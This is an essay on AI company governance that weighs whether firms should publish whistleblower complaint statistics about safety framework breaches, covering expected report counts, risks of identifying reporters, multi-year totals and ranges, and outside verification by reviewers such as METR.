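Companies often compare their hotlines by the number of reports per 100 employees. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI company has 5,000 employees and receives 1.5 reports of all kinds per 100 employees each year, and that 2% of those reports allege a breach of the safety framework.

The company would receive an average of 75 reports a year, of which 1.5 would concern the framework. It would have a 22% chance of receiving no framework reports in a year, and a 69% chance of receiving none in a given quarter.

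The estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. With 0.5 reports per 100 employees and a framework share of 1%, the company would expect one framework report every four years. With 3 reports per 100 employees and a share of 5%, it would expect 7.5 a year. An AI company where most staff work on models might have a much higher share than one that also employs thousands of salespeople.

Even at the high end, directors would learn very little about framework complaints from percentages. If the company received one report in a quarter and substantiated it, the substantiation rate would be 100%. Directors should read a short summary of every framework case, with the reporter's identity removed, and use percentages only for the hotline as a whole.

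### The case for publishing

Publishing complaint statistics would let people outside the company check whether its complaints system does anything. A board may not notice that complaints have stopped, or may be too close to the executives to ask why. Journalists, regulators and investors could ask, and they could compare companies if the companies counted complaints in the same way.

Publishing complaint statistics might also make staff trust the system more. An employee deciding whether to report a missing test has little evidence that reporting works, and AIWI's research suggests that some staff expect a report to be ineffective, or even a trap. Employees might be more willing to come forward if the company published that it had substantiated several complaints, corrected the problems and kept the reporters in their jobs.

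AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies, which found that companies with more reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines and fewer material lawsuits. The reports may not have caused the difference, and most of them had nothing to do with AI. Executives may fear that a high count would make the company look badly run, but even with these limits, the study is a good reason not to treat a high count as a sign of misconduct.

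### The case against publishing

The most serious objection to publishing complaint statistics is that they can expose reporters when there are few complaints. In "the missed test", the investigator could question the team leader without mentioning a complaint. If the company later published that it had received and substantiated one anonymous complaint about biological testing, the team would know that someone had reported them and might work out who had looked for the results.

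Publication could also discourage reports. An employee might not want a private complaint to become part of a public statistic, and executives who expect bad publicity might press managers to settle complaints before anyone files them. A company could lower its count by classifying noncompliance reports as informal questions or safety concerns. At OpenAI, a review of a safety concern can end without a ruling on whether there was a breach, so a published count of substantiated breaches might omit that concern.

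Companies also have legal reasons to be cautious. A figure for substantiated breaches could prompt California's Attorney General to investigate, or help shareholders sue. The risk depends on which document the company breached. A breach of Anthropic's RSP, which the company describes as voluntary, would not automatically violate SB 53.

A company should have to answer for a serious breach, so legal exposure is a weak excuse for hiding one. The greater danger is that investigators who know the company will publish their findings become reluctant to substantiate any complaint. Directors could guard against this by having someone outside the company re-examine a few unsubstantiated complaints each year.

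A company can avoid much of the conflict between accountability and anonymity by publishing breaches instead of complaints. Anthropic's 2024 disclosure described four shortfalls without attributing any of them to a staff report. A company could publish a similar list every year, combining breaches found by auditors, managers and complainants, and explain how it corrected each one. The public needs to know that a test was missed and how the company responded more than it needs to know who noticed. The list would not show whether the complaints channel works, so there is still a case for publishing some complaint statistics.

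### Multi-year totals, ranges and outside verification

Combining several years of complaints makes it harder to link a complaint to a particular event. The company that expects 1.5 framework reports a year would expect 4.5 over three years, and a reader could not tell when any of them arrived. But a sudden rise in complaints might stay hidden for up to three years, so directors should continue to see every case.

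The reporting periods should not overlap. Suppose a company says it received four reports from 2027 to 2029 and six from 2028 to 2030. Readers can work out that it received two more in 2030 than in 2027. If they already know it received none in 2027, they can tell it received two in 2030.

Ranges hide small numbers better, because readers who see "fewer than five" cannot tell whether anyone complained. But the company in the example would publish "fewer than five" in about 98% of years, so readers would learn almost nothing from it. Over three years, the chance of a total below five falls to about 53%, which makes the range more informative while still protecting individuals. A sensible compromise would be to publish detailed annual figures for the whole hotline and a three-year range for framework complaints.

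Neither method shows whether the company counted honestly or whether staff were too frightened to report. An outside verifier could check both by reading the case files and speaking to staff in private. METR's 2025 review shows why follow-up questions are valuable. Anthropic first indicated that its training put negligible pressure on the reasoning its models write out before answering. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

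The same review shows how limited such checks can be. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to a separate checklist of assumptions. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system and allowed METR to contact them and other employees privately, but METR had completed only one interview by the time it published. Someone who had suffered for making a complaint might be especially reluctant to volunteer in front of colleagues. Whoever verifies complaint statistics should choose which employees to approach and give staff a way to contact the verifier without the company knowing.

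The outside organisation that reviews Anthropic's compliance with the RSP could also check that Anthropic had investigated every report, documented it, and included it in the quarterly updates to the board. But the review covers procedure rather than substance, so it would not establish whether an "unsubstantiated" finding was correct. To check that, Anthropic would need to give a technical expert access to a sample of closed cases.

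The verifier could also publish a conclusion without the underlying numbers, stating whether the board had received complete figures, whether any serious case was overdue, and whether the company had restricted the verifier's access to files or staff. This would be most useful at a company with only one or two complaints, where publishing even a range might identify someone.
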